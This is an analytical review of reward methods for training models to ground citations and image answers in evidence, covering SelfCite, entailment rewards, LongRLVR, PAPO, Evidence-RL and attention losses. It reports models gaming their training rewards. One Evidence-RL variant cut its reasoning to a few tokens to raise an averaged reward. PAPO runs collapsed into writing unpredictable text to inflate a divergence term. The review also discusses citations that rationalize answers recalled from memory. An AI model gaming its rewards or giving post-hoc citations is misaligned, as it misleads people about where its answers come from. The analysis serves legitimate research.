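On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions and summaries over long documents, the starting model had an average citation F1 of 73.8. Best-of-ten selection raised it to 77.5, and training raised it to 77.9 with no extra sampling. Applying best-of-ten selection to the trained model gave 79.1. ContextCite, which fits a regression to random deletions, scored 68.9 with 256 passes per response.

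That last comparison favours SelfCite, because ContextCite was run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which lacked LongCite's citation training. In a fairer test, Chuang and colleagues started from the same Llama model and taught it the citation format with 11,000 examples labelled by ContextCite. The model scored 65.7 after this stage, 69.9 after SimPO and 71.5 with selection added. SelfCite's advantage over ContextCite is then between 1 and 3 points, though the trained model also needs far less computation to produce its citations. The first stage lowered answer correctness from 71.7 to 64.6.

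The gains are still convincing because the reward and the benchmark measure different things. The reward uses only the model's own probabilities to measure how much an answer depends on the cited sentences, while GPT-4o judged whether those sentences support the answer. In long documents full of details the model is unlikely to know, the sentences an answer depends on are usually the ones that support it.

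### Citing after the fact

In every SelfCite pair, the two responses contain the same statements, word for word. The probabilities of those statements largely cancel in SimPO's comparison, so the model learns mainly from the difference in citations, which teaches it what to cite for a statement it has already made. The pairs do not favour statements taken from the document over ones recalled from memory, so answer correctness barely rose, from 69.6 to 69.8.

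The output format, in which the model writes each statement before its citation, makes this limitation easy to miss. If the statement came from memory, the citation can only be a rationalization. Command R+, the system that Wallat and colleagues tested, also works in this order, drafting an answer without citations and then producing a version with them. They ran the planted-words test that Khan and Bhuyan later adapted. The model cited the document containing the planted phrase 12% of the time when that document was random, and 57% of the time when it was one the model had judged relevant but not cited. The 57% therefore measures how often planted words led to a citation under favourable conditions, not the share of the model's ordinary citations that were rationalizations.

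SelfCite's score reflects the difference, since citing the document in the earlier "Berlin" example earns only about 0.1. But SelfCite compares citations only with each other and has no threshold like CTRL-RAG's. Citing the supporting document therefore still scores higher than citing nothing, which would earn −0.1. Wallat and colleagues argue that a faithful model should leave such a statement uncited or credit its own memory. SelfCite would train the model to cite the document anyway, which helps readers check the fact but misleads those who want to know where the answer came from.

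### Rewards for support

A more common approach rewards citations that support the answer, without measuring whether the answer depends on them. This usually requires a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used such a classifier to train LLaMA-2-7B. The model gained 0.2 for each sentence that its cited passages entailed and lost 0.2 for each sentence they did not. It gained or lost the same amount for each citation, depending on whether the citation helped support the sentence, and for each expected fact, depending on whether the answer contained it. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations, the share of sentences supported by their citations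 rose from 49.7% to 60.9%. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, removing the citation rewards cut this share from 77.7% to 49.5%, while the share of expected facts in the answers rose by only a percentage point.

Huang and colleagues then inspected 30 responses from their best model. Just under a third of the citation errors were irrelevant citations. In some of these, no passage was relevant, and the model seemed to answer from memory but cited something anyway. An entailment reward penalises those cases. But if a passage happens to support the remembered answer, the model gets the same reward as if it had taken the answer from the passage.

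Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, used GRPO instead. A correct statement earned 0.5, and its citation added 0.5 if it supported the statement or subtracted 0.5 if it did not. Incorrect statements earned nothing for their citations. A second stage also rewarded the model for declining questions that the documents could not answer. The average of the correctness, refusal and citation scores rose by 11.5 points in models that reason before answering and by 7.0 in those that don't. The results varied by model, and Qwen3-4B without reasoning got worse on ASQA.

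When Sim and colleagues removed the penalty for bad citations, two Qwen3 models answered nearly every question, although the documents could answer only 64%, 30% and 21% of the questions in the three test sets. The team also found reasoning that contradicted the final answer. In one case, the model worked out that Josef Bican had scored the most goals in world football, with 805, and then replied that it could not find an answer in the search results. Adding a reward for consistency between the reasoning and the decision to answer increased that consistency by 8% but lowered the overall score by 1.2%.

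*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies an entailment reward to heart diagnoses from intensive-care records and to bar exam questions. For the diagnoses, the NLI model compares the written reasoning with one section of the record at a time, always alongside the patient's main complaint and recent history. Each section's score is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction. The reward uses the score furthest from zero, so scores of 0.7, 0.1 and −0.4 give 0.7, and the contradiction has no effect.

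They rescale this score to run from 0 to 1 and give it a weight of 2, while correctness and valid formatting each have a weight of 1. The score counts even when the diagnosis is wrong, so a wrong diagnosis with fully supported reasoning earns 3 points out of 4, as much as a correct diagnosis whose reasoning the record neither supports nor contradicts.

For Llama-3.2-3B, diagnostic F1 and average grounding, here meaning the NLI score on a scale from −100 to 100, changed as follows:

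| Training | Diagnostic F1 | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 45.3 |
| Correctness and format | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Correctness, format and grounding | 54.5 | 77.0 |

The paper says that the method improves grounding "without sacrificing task accuracy". This is true compared with the untrained model, but all of the improvement in accuracy came from the correctness reward, and adding the grounding reward lowered accuracy by 3 points. It also lowered the accuracy of two Gemma models, by 3 and 5 points. On the bar exam, Llama-3.1-8B's share of correct answers with strong support rose from 33% to 68%, but the test had only 173 questions.

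To check whether the models had merely learned to get high scores from the NLI model used in training, Tamo and colleagues scored the diagnoses again with a different one. The share that were both correct and supported had risen by 1 to 16 points, compared with 5 to 30 under the original scorer. They suggest that the second scorer was less sensitive because it had no biomedical training, but some of the gap could equally come from fitting the first scorer. They conclude that the gains reflect genuine use of the evidence. Neither scorer can show this, because a model could guess the diagnosis from the main complaint, paraphrase the record as its reasoning, and still score highly on both.

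### Rewarding the choice of evidence

*LongRLVR* (Chen, Shieh and Bing, 2026) reverses the usual order by having the model list the numbers of the passages it needs from a long document before it answers. The reward compares this list with annotated evidence.

Their case for doing so starts from a weakness of correctness rewards. Suppose a question needs four passages, the model selects each one independently with probability 0.1, and it answers correctly only if it has all four. Selecting one of them helps only when the other three are already there, which happens with probability 0.1³, or one time in a thousand. In their analysis, the training signal for selecting a passage is its covariance with the reward:

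signal = p(1 − p) × (mean reward if selected − mean reward if not selected)

In this example, the signal is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.00009. A reward of 0.25 for each needed passage, regardless of the final answer, adds a signal of 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0225, which is 250 times as large and doesn't depend on finding the other passages.

The proof for GRPO covers subtracting the group's mean reward but not dividing by its standard deviation. Dividing makes the update larger when a group contains a rare success, but it can't help groups with no successes. At a success rate of one in 10,000, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight would contain a success.

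A more serious limit is the assumption that success depends on which passages the model lists. The model still has the whole document when it answers, so it may use a passage it never listed. If it can answer from memory, the list doesn't affect correctness, so the correctness reward provides no signal about which passages to list. LongRLVR's evidence reward still distinguishes good lists from bad ones on such questions, so GRPO can use it to train the model. But this trains the model to name the right passages, not necessarily to use them.

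Rewarding recall alone would encourage the model to list every passage, so Chen and colleagues use an F-score that weights recall above precision. They split each training document into 64 passages. If four are needed, listing all 64 scores 0.25, while listing the right four plus four others scores 0.83. The model receives most of this reward only if its answer is correct. A correct answer earns 2 points with a perfect list and 1 with a useless list, while a wrong answer with a perfect list earns 0.1.

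Performance peaked when the ungated part was 10% of the evidence reward and was lower with a full gate, which leaves too little signal early in training. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) uses a full gate when training search agents, adding its citation reward only to correct answers, but still reports a benefit over rewarding correctness alone.

The training data were 46,000 questions that a large Qwen model wrote about books, papers and code, marking the necessary passages as it did so. The same model then rated the questions for quality. Accuracy on three long-document benchmarks was:

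| Model and training | RULER-QA | LongBench v2 | LongReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 62.8 | 30.4 | 49.3 |
| Correctness only | 67.8 | 32.4 | 49.6 |
| LongRLVR | 80.3 | 36.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M, untrained | 65.0 | 33.0 | 66.5 |
| Correctness only | 66.9 | 32.4 | 69.3 |
| LongRLVR | 78.7 | 38.6 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M, untrained | 75.2 | 40.2 | 73.6 |
| Correctness only | 73.2 | 39.8 | 72.3 |
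| LongRLVR | 88.9 | 46.5 | 78.4 |

LongRLVR beat the correctness reward in all nine comparisons, by 4 to 16 points. The 14B model got slightly worse with the correctness reward alone. When the 7B model was trained with that reward, its recall of needed passages stayed low, as the theory predicts. Rewarding only the choice of evidence raised LongBench v2 scores quickly, but they later declined.

These gains in accuracy are much larger than SelfCite's, perhaps partly because a list written before the answer can guide it, while a citation written afterwards cannot change the statement it follows. Evidence from other citation rewards is mixed. In *MCite-RL* (2026), which trains a model to cite regions of document images, removing the citation rewards lowered answer accuracy from 60.0% to 54.2%. In *DR Tulu* (2025), on agents that write long research reports, the average score was 61.2 when the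 citation reward was turned off halfway through training and 60.6 when it was left on. This doesn't show whether the reward had helped before then.

### What each reward can detect

The three kinds of reward fail in different situations:

| Situation | Removing the cited text | Checking entailment | Matching annotated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers from memory and cites a supporting passage | Low score | High score | High score |
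| The model misreads a passage and cites it | High score | Low score | High score, mostly withheld by the correctness gate |
| The model uses good evidence that the annotators missed | High score | High score | Low score |
| The model adds harmless but unnecessary sentences to a good citation | Same or higher score | Same score, unless each citation is also checked separately | Lower score |

A model can answer from memory and then cite text that supports the answer. Only removing the cited text can expose this, and in SelfCite's reward only the necessity term does so. The sufficiency term doesn't help, because a model that has memorized the capital of Germany will give "Berlin" a high probability whichever sentences remain. *REFACT* (2026) uses a related reward for whether the cited facts are enough to answer the question. Adding it gave the best average results for two Qwen3 models, but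 it also measures what the citation contains, and a model can cite sufficient facts without having used them.

A removal test cannot distinguish a correct reading from a misreading, because deleting a table the model misread also makes the wrong figure it took from that table much less likely. A reward for citations that are faithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense would therefore need an entailment check as well as a removal test.

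## Rewarding answers that depend on the right part of an image

SelfCite can delete the text behind a statement because the model cites it by sentence number. Answers about images rarely include such citations, so Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, hid most of the image at random. Before that, they had trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads both images and text, using GRPO with a correctness reward, and sorted 200 of its mistakes by hand. In 67% of them, the model had misread the image, for instance by attaching the label x to the wrong side of a figure. A correctness reward penalises misreadings and arithmetic mistakes equally.

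### Masking most of the image

Their method, PAPO, divides the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and blacks out each one with probability 0.6. The model scores its own sampled response twice, with the original image and with the masked one, and training pushes the two sets of probabilities apart. PAPO maximises

J = J_GRPO + γ KL(π ‖ π_mask) − η₁ H(π) − η₂ H(π_mask)

J_GRPO is the ordinary GRPO objective, including its penalty for drifting from the reference model. π and π_mask are the model's next-token probabilities with the original and the masked image. The KL divergence between them is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different. H is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The weights γ, η₁ and η₂ set the strength of each term.

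The KL term is an attribution loss, so it acts directly on every token of every sampled response, including responses that turn out to be wrong. PAPO has no equivalent of CTRL-RAG's correctness gate. The paper estimates the term from the ratio r between a token's probability with the original image and its probability with the masked one:

r − log r − 1

A token that is equally likely with both images contributes 0, and one that is 20 times as likely with the original contributes 20 − 3 − 1 = 16. The standard estimator of this divergence inverts the ratio and would give about 2 for the second token. If the code follows the printed formula, a few tokens with extreme ratios can dominate the term. Under that formula, a token that is 20 times less likely with the original contributes about 2, so the term encourages sensitivity to the image whether the image raises or lowers a token's probability.

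Random masking worked better than masking the squares that a separate vision model picked out as salient. Wang and colleagues suggest that masking salient squares removes whole objects and teaches the model to attend to all of them indiscriminately. Blacking out the entire image helped least, with the 3B model averaging 48.5 over the test sets, compared with 47.9 for plain GRPO.

PAPO treats all tokens alike. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the same kind of comparison to measure how much each token depends on the image, and found that a small share of tokens accounts for most of the dependence.

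### Why training can collapse

The divergence has no upper limit. The model can increase it by making its response more likely with the full image, but only until the probability reaches 1. It can also make the response less likely with the masked image, which can increase the divergence indefinitely even if the model reads the image no better. For example, cutting a token's probability with the masked image from 0.5 to 0.05 adds 2.3 to the log ratio, and cutting it again to 0.005 adds another 2.3.

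When Wang and colleagues trained a 7B model with γ = 0.02 and no entropy penalty, it began to insert unrelated words and numbers into its reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini rated its responses about 18% less relevant to the question than those of a model trained with plain GRPO. The divergence also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to raise the divergence by writing unpredictable text.

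As an early warning of the collapse, entropy rises with both the original and the masked image, and a growing share of tokens hits GRPO's limit on the size of an update. The rise in entropy makes sense because when the model lowers the probability of its own response under the masked image, that probability has to go to other tokens.

The safe range for γ is narrow. On the 3B model, the average score rose from 48.6 at γ = 0.005 to 49.3 at 0.01 and 49.9 at 0.02, then fell to 34.4 at 0.04, where training collapsed. Larger models are more sensitive, since the 7B model collapsed at 0.02. Using a fully black image also makes training collapse earlier.

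The last two terms of the objective, which Wang and colleagues call the double entropy loss, penalise the entropy of the model's output with the original image and with the masked one. On the 7B model, penalising entropy with only the masked image delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Three other remedies prevented it: a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model (average score 60.4), an entropy penalty with only the original image (61.1), and both entropy penalties together (61.7). Plain GRPO scored 58.8.

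The double penalty prevents collapse only if it is strong enough. At a strength of 0.01, the run still collapsed late in training. The resulting model nevertheless averaged 59.4 across benchmarks, above plain GRPO, because it scored 92.5 on a counting test, so a good average doesn't rule out a collapse. A run with γ = 0.04 fails even with the penalty.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CFPO*, had the same problem with a related KL term. With a weight of 0.02 and no reference penalty, entropy rose sharply and the average score was 56.4. Halving the weight and adding an entropy penalty raised the average score to 58.5.

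### How much PAPO improved accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested PAPO on top of GRPO and on top of DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the reference penalty and resamples any group whose answers are all correct or all wrong. The average scores were:

| Model and method | Without PAPO | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 47.9 | 49.9 |
| 7B, GRPO | 58.8 | 61.7 |
| 3B, DAPO | 52.4 | 55.2 |
| 7B, DAPO | 55.0 | 63.2 |

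The paper's headline figure, a relative improvement of 17.5%, comes from the last row. But the DAPO baseline in that row collapsed late in training, which is why it scored below the 7B model trained with GRPO. When Wang and colleagues added an ordinary entropy penalty, the baseline reached 62.3. Most of the 8-point gain therefore came from avoiding the collapse, and the masked image accounts for at most 0.9 points.

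The other 7B result is not much more reliable. More than half of the gain over GRPO came from the counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9 to 89.8. The PAPO run also had entropy penalties that the GRPO run lacked. In a separate comparison without the reference penalty, the 7B model scored 61.3 with GRPO and 61.5 with PAPO, while the 3B model scored 50.2 and 53.2. So PAPO probably helps the smaller model. But on a partly different set of tests, Yu and colleagues found smaller gains for the 3B model, from 53.9 to 54.6 with GRPO and from 55.6 to 57.2 with DAPO.

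Wang and colleagues also took 60 questions on which the GRPO model had misread the image. PAPO answered 41% of them correctly, also misread the image in 24%, and made a different kind of error in 25%. Better perception may explain some of the corrections, but because the models sample their answers at random, the GRPO model would also have fixed some of these errors on a second attempt. The paper does not report how many.

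To test whether a model trained to depend on images would be distracted by irrelevant ones, Wang and colleagues added an image of pure noise to text-only exam questions. The 7B model scored 50.8 after GRPO and 50.6 after PAPO, so PAPO did no visible harm, but it made each training step of the 7B model about 40% slower.

### From the whole image to one region

Masking most of an image can show that an answer depends on the image, but not which part it depends on. Suppose someone asks how many wheels are visible on a car. A model might recognise a sedan and answer "four" from general knowledge, without counting the wheels. Its answer still depends on the image, because the model needs the image to tell that the car is a sedan. To detect this shortcut, one has to hide the wheels and leave the rest of the car visible.

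It is less obvious how to hide parts of an image than parts of a text, because the model can see a black rectangle too. A good replacement removes the evidence without adding evidence for something else. Yu and colleagues intervened inside the model, on the image tokens that received unusually high attention from the question. Replacing the content of those tokens with the average over all image tokens gave an accuracy of 55.3 after training, and adding noise gave 55.0. Using the average text token gave 53.9, no better than plain GRPO. *VC-OPD* (2026), which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, compared several ways to corrupt the image and chose to mask a random 60% of the squares. Substituting an unrelated image did much worse, as did substituting another tool's output in Hu and colleagues' experiments on 3D rooms.

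*Evidence-RL* (2026) builds a reward on the same principle, which it calls counterfactual evidence disentanglement (CED). Each training question comes with a box around an object. The boxes come from COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. Each box is only a proposed location for the evidence, because nobody has checked that it contains the evidence for its question.

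The procedure replaces the image tokens inside the box with the mean of the neighbouring tokens. It does this after the vision encoder has run, so the rest of the representation doesn't change. It then applies the removal test to the sampled answer, and s(box) is the resulting fall in log-probability.

A fall might only mean that any such edit upsets the model. The procedure therefore makes the same replacement in three other regions of about the same size that hardly overlap the box, and expresses the fall for the box relative to theirs:

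m = tanh( (s(box) − mean of the other falls) / standard deviation of the other falls )

Tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, so this margin cannot grow without limit, unlike PAPO's term. It is positive if the answer depends more on the box than on the comparison regions. However, three regions give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and if that estimate happens to be small, it can push m close to 1 or −1.

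The margin then enters a soft correctness gate. With A as a score for the answer's correctness, the reward is

R = A × ½(1 + tanh(m/0.2)) + 0.1m

### Two correct answers with different rewards

In the paper's main example, the model must count the wheels on a car whose wheels are unusually arranged. Two responses in the same group give the correct answer, "4". In the first, the model reasons that a sedan has two wheels at the front and two at the back. In the second, it finds one front wheel, two rear wheels and a spare. A correctness reward would give both responses the same score, but CED gives the first a reward of 0.11 and the second 0.78.

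These figures fit an answer score of about 0.70 and margins of −0.15 and 0.8. For example, hiding each of the three comparison regions might lower the answer's log-probability by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, which gives a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If hiding the box lowers the log-probability of the first answer by 0.54, slightly less than the mean, m is −0.15. The gate is then 0.18, and the reward is 0.70 × 0.18 − 0.015 = 0.11. If the fall for the second answer is 1.04, m is 0.8, the gate is almost exactly 1, and the reward is 0.70 + 0.08 = 0.78.

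A difference of half a unit in log-probability thus multiplies the reward by seven. The gate is so steep that a badly placed box can give a wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one. A correct answer with a margin of −0.3 gets about 0.003, while a wrong answer with a margin of 0.8 gets 0.08 from the last term alone. The paper describes that term as a small tiebreaker, but GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. If every answer in a group is wrong, only the tiebreaker separates their rewards, and GRPO scales it up into full-sized advantages for the answers that depend most on the box.

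The formulas also don't explain how two identical answers can get different margins. Given the same image and question, the probability of "4" is the same for both responses. The default version scores only the final answer, so the reasoning before it presumably stays in the prompt. Hu and colleagues avoid this arrangement because the reasoning can give the answer away. Once a response has listed one front wheel, two rear wheels and a spare, hiding the wheels should hardly lower the probability of "4", and the careful response would then get the lower margin. In the wheel example the careful response got the higher margin, but another example in the paper is less reassuring. Three responses answered "2" when the question was how many colours other than blue appear on a fruit sticker. The highest reward, 0.92, went to the one that listed three colours (orange, white and black).

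### Whether the score follows the evidence

*Evidence-RL* tests the score itself in several ways. On counting questions, hiding the object's box lowered the answer's log-probability by 2.57 on average, while hiding a comparison region lowered it by 0.64. Hiding the box had the larger effect in 63% of cases. This share dropped to 40% when a blank image replaced the photograph, so the signal comes from the picture. On questions about whether an object is present, hiding the box had the larger effect in only 55% of cases.

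The random-box test replaced the proposed box with one around a randomly chosen object. The average margin fell from 0.268 to 0.015, and the random box beat the comparison regions 49% of the time, which is chance. In another test on 41 counting questions, the margin shrank from 0.50 to 0.22 as the box overlapped less with the original. The reward therefore depends on where the box is, not just on how much of the image it hides.

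However, these tests only measured scores, and no model was trained with random boxes. CED could also help simply by breaking ties between rewards. In a test with fixed candidate answers, the correctness reward was identical for all the answers in 95% of groups, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. With CED, the rewards were identical in 3.5% of groups. Random noise would break ties just as well, so the spread of rewards alone does not show that the model learns to use evidence. Training with random boxes would separate the two explanations. Hu and colleagues trained a separate agent for each way of replacing the evidence, so their comparison is more informative on this point.

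### The matched comparison

The central experiment trained Qwen3.5-9B on 15,314 questions about attributes, counts and positions in COCO photographs. Runs with different rewards used the same data and 2,000 training steps. The model averaged 73.80 over nine benchmarks with CED and 61.22 with correctness alone, compared with 62.46 before this training. The method from *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, which *Evidence-RL* wrongly describes as using attention weights, scored 60.68, and PAPO scored 41.07.

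PAPO's score again reflects the collapse. A quarter of its outputs contained repeated segments, and 58% ran to the limit of 24,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues had found that larger models need the double entropy penalty, but *Evidence-RL* does not report whether this run included it, so the result is weak evidence of how a properly tuned PAPO would compare.

The 12.58-point gap between CED and the correctness reward may overstate CED's advantage, because the control is suspiciously weak. Correctness training lowered accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, from 66.21 to 36.00. Practice at counting objects seems unlikely to cause a 30-point drop on exam questions unless something went wrong with the length or format of the model's answers. The paper calls the drop negative transfer but does not show what the control's MMMU answers looked like.

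The control scored below the untrained model on five of the nine benchmarks, and those five account for about three quarters of CED's advantage over the control. On the other four, CED led by 20.2 points on HallusionBench, which tests for visual illusions and hallucinations, and by 0.2 to 4.4 points on the rest. The smallest lead was on VLMsAreBlind, a set of simple questions about drawn shapes. The untrained model scored 46.44 on it, the control 72.90 and CED 73.10, so rewarding correctness alone produced almost all of the gain.

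The starting scores are doubtful too. Qwen, which developed the model, has published its own results for five of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Published by Qwen | Untrained, in *Evidence-RL* | Correctness only | CED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 78.4 | 66.2 | 36.0 | 75.7 |
| VLMsAreBlind | 93.7 | 46.4 | 72.9 | 73.1 |
| MathVista | 85.7 | 80.0 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| MMBench | 90.1 | 88.0 | 79.4 | 88.6 |
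| HallusionBench | 69.3 | 47.2 | 57.9 | 78.1 |

Qwen's reported scores for the untrained model are higher than those in *Evidence-RL* on all five benchmarks, and higher than the CED-trained model's scores on all but HallusionBench. Differences in prompts, length limits and benchmark versions may explain this. But if the untrained model lost points in *Evidence-RL* for reasons unrelated to vision, such as reaching the length limit before answering, training could recover those points without changing how the model uses images. The untrained model's VLMsAreBlind score in *Evidence-RL* may be a mistake, because the paper gives the same score, 46.44, for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older and weaker model.

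Three runs of CED with different random seeds agreed to within about half a point on every benchmark, so chance does not explain the gains. The method also raised the average for all three other models, by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 5.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 1.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B. These gains are measured against the untrained models, so they include any improvement that a correctness reward alone would have produced.

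FREAK comes closest to testing dependence on evidence, because its images show things that contradict expectations, such as glasses with one arm or a rickshaw with three tyres. The untrained 9B model scored 9.95, the control 18.73 and CED 23.12, so correctness training supplied two thirds of the improvement. CED probably added something, and its 4.39-point lead over the control is a more believable estimate of its effect than the 12.58-point average.

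The paper also reports accuracy on eight text-only benchmarks, covering common sense, science and factual questions, to check whether CED had damaged the model's abilities without images. Accuracy fell by 0.27 points on average and by no more than 1.5 points on any benchmark. Running the control through the same tests might have shown why its MMMU score fell so far. With a blank image, the trained model sometimes declines to answer a question that the untrained one gets right from general knowledge.

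### Shorter reasoning for a higher reward

*Evidence-RL* also tried a version that scores the whole chain of reasoning and averages the margin over its tokens. The model describes what it sees in its reasoning, so this seems a natural improvement. In training, this version earned a reward of 0.259, compared with −0.009 for the default.

It achieved this by writing less. On counting questions, its chains of reasoning averaged 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 for the default version. On HallusionBench, they averaged 3.8 tokens, compared with 82.1. When asked how many beds are in a picture, the default model describes a loft bed with an upper and a lower bunk and concludes that there are two, while the other model writes "The beds/2".

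Averaging the margin over all tokens gives the model an incentive to drop connecting words. Suppose 3 of the 49 tokens in a chain name objects and have a margin of 0.8, while the other 46 are connecting words with a margin of 0.05. The average is about 0.10. If the model drops all the connecting words, the average rises to 0.8, although it uses the image no better than before. Dividing CTRL-RAG's reward by the number of tokens creates the same incentive.

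The version with shortened reasoning gained almost as much on the benchmarks, improving on the untrained model by an average of 10.60 points, compared with 11.34 for the default. It scored lower on MMMU (68.2 compared with 75.7) but higher on FREAK (30.4 compared with 23.1). Average accuracy alone would not show that the model had almost stopped explaining its answers. The result also suggests that most of the benchmark gain does not require the model to describe the evidence in words.

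Scoring only the final answer removes this incentive, because cutting the reasoning doesn't increase the reward. The reward also no longer measures whether the reasoning describes the image correctly.

### Changing the decisive detail

*Evidence-RL* reports accuracy after training but does not compare how much the CED model and the control depend on the relevant region. In *VisualFLIP*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a way to test this dependence without using probabilities. Their benchmark has 687 pairs of images. Both images in a pair come with the same question, but a small edit changes the correct answer, for example by turning an 8 kg weight into a 4 kg one. Among the pairs where a model gets at least one image right, they count how often it gives the same answer to both.

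The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so in 53% of such pairs, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.5 and 6.8% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Much of the problem these rewards address is therefore a weakness of small or older models. Ignoring the evidence is also only one source of error. When Hu and colleagues masked the tool results behind 317 wrong answers by their supervised agent, 103 stayed the same.

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a region-based reward. They blend noise into a box around the relevant object, measure the resulting KL divergence, and rank the eight responses to each question by it. The rank adds between −0.10 and +0.10 to the correctness reward. Unlike CED's gate, this adjustment can never place a wrong answer above a correct one. Longer responses still have an advantage, because the divergence is summed over tokens and ranking preserves the order of the sums.

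The share of repeated answers, averaged over four kinds of edit, was 48.8% before training, 44.1% after training for correctness and 42.6% with the region reward added. The share of pairs with both answers correct was 12.2% with correctness alone and 13.7% with the region reward. The reward helped most when the edit changed an object's colour, label or value, where the share of repeated answers fell from 50.4% to 45.3%. It did not help when the edit changed a rule, such as the axis of a mirror, because a box around an object does not cover such a rule. These figures come from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be chance.

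## Training on gradients and attention weights

Rewards based on removing parts of the input depend on what replaces the deleted text or pixels. Gradients and attention weights avoid this problem because they are computed from the intact input. Training can also raise or lower them directly, without relying on the model to sample a better answer.

### Penalising sensitivity to irrelevant features

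Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, trained small classifiers to stop relying on features that an annotator had marked as irrelevant. Their loss has three terms:

loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ Σ (A × ∂/∂x Σ log ŷ)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term, cross-entropy, favours correct answers. In the second term, x is an input feature, and A is 1 if the annotator marked that feature as irrelevant for the example and 0 otherwise. The inner sum adds the log-probabilities of all classes, so the term is large when a small change in a marked feature would change the prediction. The third term is ordinary weight decay, which keeps the network's weights θ small.

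One could instead reward large gradients on the relevant features. But while the gradient on an irrelevant feature should be zero, nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a relevant one should be, and often it should be small. If a network assigns 99% probability to an image showing a seven, brightening one pixel of the seven hardly changes the prediction, even though the seven is the reason for it.

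Summing over classes keeps the penalty effective when the model is confident. Suppose a two-class model gives an irrelevant feature a weight of 2 and is 99% sure of its answer. The gradient of the predicted class's log-probability is 2 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.02, so a penalty on that class alone would almost vanish, even though the model relies on the feature as much as ever. The gradient of the summed log-probabilities is 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.99) = −1.96, so the penalty remains large. Ross and colleagues report only that summing gave slightly more stable results.

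The penalty contains a derivative with respect to the input, so reducing it requires differentiating that derivative with respect to the weights. One backward pass computes the input gradients, and a second runs back through the first. Drucker and Le Cun used this technique, called double backpropagation, in 1992 to penalise all of a network's input gradients. The 2017 method was new in penalising only the gradients for inputs an annotator had marked.

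The main experiment used Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which one corner of every training image has a grey square whose shade reveals the digit. In the test images, the shade is random. Without the penalty, the network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy to about 96%, the same level as on ordinary digits.

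A second dataset combined flower measurements with breast tumour measurements, so that both predicted the label. Removing the flower measurements at test time lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%, but made almost no difference after training with the penalty. In a third dataset, two rules separated the classes perfectly, and the network always learned the same one. Marking the pixels used in that rule made the network learn the other rule. This required annotations for about 5% of the images, or only 50 images if every training batch included some of them.

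Good validation accuracy is not enough to justify a choice of λ₁, because validation data often contain the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. If λ₁ is raised far beyond that point, the network does no better than guessing.

These results are convincing when somebody knows the shortcut and can point to it. Training language models to use supplied evidence is harder. None of the grounding methods in the earlier sections or the attention methods below trains on an input gradient. Others may have tried it, but there are clear obstacles.

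The second backward pass takes a lot of compute in a large model. The sum over classes also makes little sense for a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, since it would mostly reflect tokens the model would never write. Scoring only the answer's tokens would bring back the loophole for confident predictions. Most importantly, the penalty targets distraction rather than memory. A model that answers "Berlin" from memory has almost no gradient on any document, relevant or not, so it would receive almost no penalty.

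### Giving attention a target

Training on attention weights needs only an ordinary backward pass. *Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EASE, which trains the attention weights of models that answer questions about images. Each training question comes with boxes around the evidence in the image. GPT-4.1-mini lists the objects someone would have to inspect to check the answer, two other models locate them, and a fourth checks the boxes. In an audit of 1,000 examples, three students judged 95.3% of the boxes valid, so these labels are more trustworthy than the unchecked boxes used for CED.

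EASE turns the boxes into a target distribution over the image. Each box becomes a smooth bump centred on its middle, and all boxes get equal weight whatever their size. A tenth of the total is spread evenly over the whole image, so that looking at the background is not forbidden. The method then takes the attention from up to 64 tokens of the response to the image, at a layer two thirds of the way through the model, and averages it over the heads. The loss is the KL divergence from this attention to the target:

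loss = loss of the underlying reinforcement learning + 0.001 × KL(attention ‖ target)

Suppose the target puts 90% of the attention inside the boxes, and the model puts 30% there. If we ignore how attention is distributed within each part, the divergence is 0.3 log(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.1) = 1.03. If the model instead puts 60% inside the boxes, the divergence drops to 0.31.

The second term applies only to correct answers. Unlike a gated reward, this loss can still train the model when every answer in a group is correct, which could help with questions the model always answers correctly from memory. However, EASE's main experiments use DAPO, which normally discards such groups.

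EASE rescales the attention weights on the image to sum to 1 before computing the loss, so it controls how attention is distributed within the image but not how much attention the image receives. A token with 2% of its attention on the image and 98% on the text can match the target perfectly if that 2% falls in the right place. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

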